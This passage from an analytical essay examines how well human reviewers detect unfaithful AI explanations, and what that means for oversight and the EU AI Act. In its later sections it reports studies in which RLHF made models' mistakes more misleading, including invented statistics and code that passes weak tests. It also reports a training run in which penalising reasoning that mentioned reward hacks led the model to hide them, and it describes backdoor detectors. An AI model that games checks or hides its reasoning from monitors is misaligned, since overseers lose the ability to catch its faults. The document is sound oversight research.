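In Park and colleagues' experiments, people and models were both worst at detecting omissions when they got the generic question. They may not have missed the same individual omissions, since showing that would require comparing their answers item by item. Berger and colleagues' data come closer to such a comparison. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person still chose the AI's wrong answer 53% of the time, so the cases that misled the AI evidently tended to mislead people too.

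Running the same checker repeatedly has a similar limit. Park and colleagues ran one checker five times on each text, and it caught omissions in 28.4% of runs. If the runs had been independent, the five together would have caught about 81% of the omissions, but they caught 42%. When the checker missed an omission once, it usually missed it in all five runs.

A checker helps a reviewer more when it uses evidence the reviewer can't see. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* compared the judge's ratings with those of a classifier that read the internal activity of a small Llama model. On explanations of wrong answers, the two sets of ratings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.05). Combining them gave a modest but statistically significant improvement over the judge alone. The result comes from only 144 explanations by one model, and the method requires access to internal activity,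 which companies seldom give to outside reviewers.

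## What detection rates mean for oversight that relies on explanations

Reviewers need a high detection rate to stop every unfaithful explanation from doing harm. A reviewer who misses most of them may still discover that a system keeps producing them, because one confirmed case may be enough to find a recurring fault.

### Stopping one output and finding a recurring fault

Gaube and colleagues make a similar distinction in their framework for human oversight. In real-time oversight, people halt or correct single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI's report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people watch a system over many tasks and may then retrain or redesign it. A third layer, compliance oversight, enforces laws and contracts. Someone who notices a problem in one layer can pass it to another.

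Suppose that 1% of a hospital model's explanations conceal the influence of a hint, and that a reviewer flags 39.4% of these and 15.5% of sound explanations, the rates Park and colleagues measured for omitted steps. The reviewer would be a poor real-time safeguard, because about 61 of every 100 unfaithful explanations would get through.

The same reviewer does better at finding the recurring fault. If the hospital investigates every flag and each investigation gives the right answer, it confirms its first unfaithful explanation after an average of 254 explanations. By then, the reviewer has missed about 1.5 unfaithful explanations, and staff have investigated about 39 false alarms. The chance of catching at least one of n unfaithful explanations is 1 − (1 − H)ⁿ, which is over 99% when n is 10.

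This formula assumes that the reviewer notices each unfaithful explanation independently and with the same probability. If unfaithful explanations read exactly like faithful ones, the reviewer flags both at the same rate, so the flagged explanations amount to a random sample. The hospital can still find the fault by investigating them, but it would do as well by choosing the same number at random without reading any.

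Even when reading explanations helps a reviewer find unfaithful ones, random checks may take less time. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one unfaithful explanation, the hospital must investigate 299 explanations chosen at random, or 119 that the reviewer has flagged. To flag 119, the reviewer must read about 760, which takes 11 hours at the 52 seconds per question that Levy and colleagues' participants needed. The reading is worthwhile if each of the 180 investigations it avoids would occupy an expert for a day, but probably not if an investigation only means running the model again without one line of the prompt.

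### Several reviewers for each explanation

An organisation could also have several people read each explanation and investigate any that at least one of them flags. With k independent reviewers, the chance of at least one flag is 1 − (1 − H)ᵏ for a faulty explanation and 1 − (1 − F)ᵏ for a sound one. The table uses the same rates for omitted steps.

| Reviewers | Faulty explanations flagged at least once | Sound explanations flagged at least once |
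|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 16% |
| 3 | 78% | 40% |
| 5 | 92% | 57% |
| 10 | 99% | 81% |

A hit rate of 92% sounds impressive, but much of the increase comes from flagging more of everything. A single reader with the same sensitivity who lowered their threshold until they flagged 57% of sound explanations would already catch about 82% of the faulty ones. The other four reviewers add about 10 points. (A majority vote has the opposite problem, since it reduces false alarms but misses even more omissions.)

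Those 10 points depend on readers missing omissions independently, meaning that one reader's miss doesn't make another reader more likely to miss the same omission. An average hit rate of 39.4% doesn't show whether this is true. Each reader might have a 39.4% chance of noticing any given omission, or all readers might notice the same 39.4% of omissions and miss the rest, in which case five reviewers would catch no more omissions than one.

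In a less extreme and more realistic case, 28% of omissions would be obvious to everyone. The other 72% would look like sound reasoning, and each reader would flag them 15.5% of the time by chance. A single reader's hit rate would again be 39.4%. Together, five readers would flag 69% of the omissions and 57% of the sound explanations, and d′ would fall from 0.75 to 0.32. All the extra hits would be chance flags on the omissions that look like sound reasoning.

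Adding reviewers may also make each one less careful. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers and identified a risk of diffusion of responsibility, in which each overseer leaves the job to the other.

### How large a test must be

An organisation that relies on reviewers to stop individual outputs needs evidence that they can. Suppose it wants to show that a reviewer catches at least 95% of unfaithful explanations, and plants known examples among the reviewer's work. A reviewer who catches exactly 95% would have a 0.95ⁿ chance of catching all n planted examples, which first falls below 5% when n is 59. Catching 59 out of 59 therefore supports a detection rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence.

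The shortest test requires a reviewer to catch 59 unfaithful explanations in a row. Allowing one miss raises the required number of explanations to 93, and allowing two raises it to 124. Even a reviewer who catches 99% of unfaithful explanations has only a 55% chance of passing the shortest test and a 76% chance of passing the one that allows a single miss.

A reviewer could pass a test containing only unfaithful explanations by flagging everything, so the test must include sound explanations too. If 1% of explanations are unfaithful and the organisation wants at least half of all flags to be right, a reviewer who catches 95% of unfaithful explanations can flag no more than 0.96% of sound ones. To show this with 95% confidence, the reviewer would have to judge 311 sound explanations without a false alarm. A reviewer who just met both standards would have a d′ of about 4. Readers in Park and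 colleagues' study had a d′ of 0.75 for omissions, so to catch 95% of omissions they would have to flag more than 80% of sound explanations.

The share of faulty items in a test also matters, because people usually flag less when they know faults are rare. If a sixth of the test items are faulty, reviewers may do better on the test than at work. Keeping 59 faulty items while lowering their share to 1% would require 5,900 explanations, which would take one reviewer 85 hours to read at 52 seconds each. Several reviewers could split the reading, but the result would then be a group average, which could hide a reviewer who misses nearly everything.

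Even a perfect score applies only to faults like the planted ones, so a reviewer who catches 59 arithmetic slips may still miss every concealed hint. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found a similar gap in an automatic detector that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier research, such a detector achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.993 on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in the prompt. A similar detector did little better than guessing on flawed programs from a model that nobody had trained to deceive.

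### When training makes faults harder to see

A test can also go out of date, because further training may change how visible a model's faults are. Wen and colleagues studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and training adjusts the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people give high ratings to convincing mistakes, training can make the model's mistakes more convincing.

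Wen and colleagues compared models before and after this training. In one task, a model answered questions about a long passage and argued for its answers. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other task, a model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong outputs. These errors count as misses here, though Wen and colleagues call them false positives.

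| Task | Source of the reward | Misses before training | Misses after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers and programs were hardly more accurate after training. People also put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after the model was trained, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

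The published totals suggest that people became less able to see mistakes, not just readier to accept outputs. Greater readiness alone would have reduced false alarms, which mostly didn't happen. Each extra miss adds one approval and one error, while each avoided false alarm adds one approval and removes one error. For programs, approvals rose by 14.3 points and errors by 14.4, so nearly all the change came from extra misses. If the false-alarm rate stayed the same, d′ fell by about 0.5.

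On the questions with ratings of similar answers, people's errors rose much more than their approvals (15.6 points against 6.0), so they must also have rejected more correct answers. With general chatbot ratings, false alarms fell only slightly. Training seems to have lowered people's sensitivity in all three cases, though this calculation assumes that the models' accuracy stayed constant, and it rose a little.

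The trained models' mistakes were harder to spot. Their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and sometimes included invented statistics that readers found persuasive. Their programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. The researchers had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests, chosen to imitate the students' checks. When they rewarded correctness instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often.

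The experiment used small models, with about 7 billion parameters each, and people judged wrong answers rather than unfaithful explanations. It is best read as early evidence that ordinary training can have this effect, not as a measure of current models.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that penalised a model for mentioning reward hacks, which are ways of getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, in its written reasoning. According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during the run. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change.

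A reader who flagged every mention of a shortcut would have caught 88.8% of shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end. Reading more carefully would not have prevented the drop, because the text no longer contained the evidence.

With the penalty, words related to shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by 26%, the number that went unmentioned roughly quadrupled. An organisation that judged the model by how often its reviewers flagged shortcuts could have concluded that the problem was going away.

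The run was not part of any model that Google released, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe the penalty as accidental and cite the result as a reason Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### What the EU AI Act requires

European law will require human oversight of many AI systems without specifying how many faults people must catch. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act says that providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with the aim of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. In the text that the European Parliament approved in 2024, which Sterz and colleagues analyse, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

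- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with the help of the available interpretation tools
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely.

These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", and none of them sets a minimum hit rate or a maximum false-alarm rate. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list as a loose collection of items, some precise and others vague. They expect technical standards and court rulings to define what counts as effective.

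They also find it odd that the law singles out automation bias when tiredness, low motivation and other biases matter too. A more serious problem is that making reviewers aware of the bias may not help much. Peters and Scharlau found that telling people to be cautious hardly changed how much of an AI's advice they accepted. A reviewer who understands automation bias well could therefore still miss most omissions.

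The requirement on interpretation also has a gap, because a reviewer can use an unfaithful explanation exactly as the provider intended and still reach a false view of why the system gave its answer. To close it, providers would have to test whether their explanations are faithful before asking anyone to rely on them.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, giving high-risk systems in eight listed categories until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than before (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Other high-risk systems have until August 2028. The amendment didn't change the oversight duties for the eight categories. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that it mainly provided more time. Regulators could use that time to decide what evidence they will accept that people can detect unfaithful explanations.

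### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively:

| Condition | What the person needs |
|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change the system or its effects |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the risk and of how to reduce it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out |
| Fitting intentions | A willingness to reduce the risk |

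Detection rates mainly bear on epistemic access. In the drug-dose case, a pharmacist may be alert, conscientious and free to reject the dose, and still be unable to tell from the explanation that the professor's opinion decided the answer. The power to stop a system doesn't help people who have no more reason to use it when an explanation is unfaithful than when it is faithful.

Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible. On this view, the pharmacist isn't responsible for missing an influence that the available evidence couldn't reveal, though organisations may blame the pharmacist anyway. Gaube and colleagues warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures by designers or employers, and that having an overseer can create an illusion of control.

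Their framework also covers what happens after a reviewer notices a problem. The reviewer needs the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a suitable intervention must be available. A pharmacist can reject one dose but can't usually retrain the model. Finding a recurring fault therefore helps only if the report reaches someone who can repair the system and has time to investigate reports that are mostly false alarms.

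### The case for imperfect review

Review can deter concealment even with a low hit rate. In an example from Schneider and colleagues, an insurer secretly uses private health information and hides this in its explanations. If the insurer gains 1 unit from each concealed case and auditors catch 39.4% of those cases, a fine of more than about 2.5 units per catch would make concealment unprofitable. The insurer would also have to keep concealing the practice, and its chance of escaping detection entirely would shrink with each case.

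This argument is weaker if the insurer can learn which kinds of concealment auditors overlook, and weaker still for a model in training. A fine works because a company expects to be caught and changes its conduct, but penalising visible faults in training can make hidden ones more common, as in Google's run. It is safer to use reviewers' flags to find and remove the cause of a fault than to penalise the text that revealed it.

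Accountability is a second reason to keep reviewers. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who expect to justify their decisions may pay closer attention. But they add that if reviewers must file a report to override the system, those without a good explanation may let the output stand. An organisation could avoid this by also asking reviewers to justify a random sample of the outputs they accept.

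Sterz and colleagues cite studies in which human operators identified errors by automated systems, and they reject the idea that oversight should be abandoned because it often fails. If a fault recurs, catching it occasionally may be enough to start an investigation that protects all later users.

Keeping explanations can be useful even when the reviewer misses the fault, because someone can test the stated reason later. If a child receives the wrong dose and the recorded explanation is that the model used 20 mg per kilogram, investigators can run the model again without the professor's opinion in the prompt and see whether it still uses that figure.
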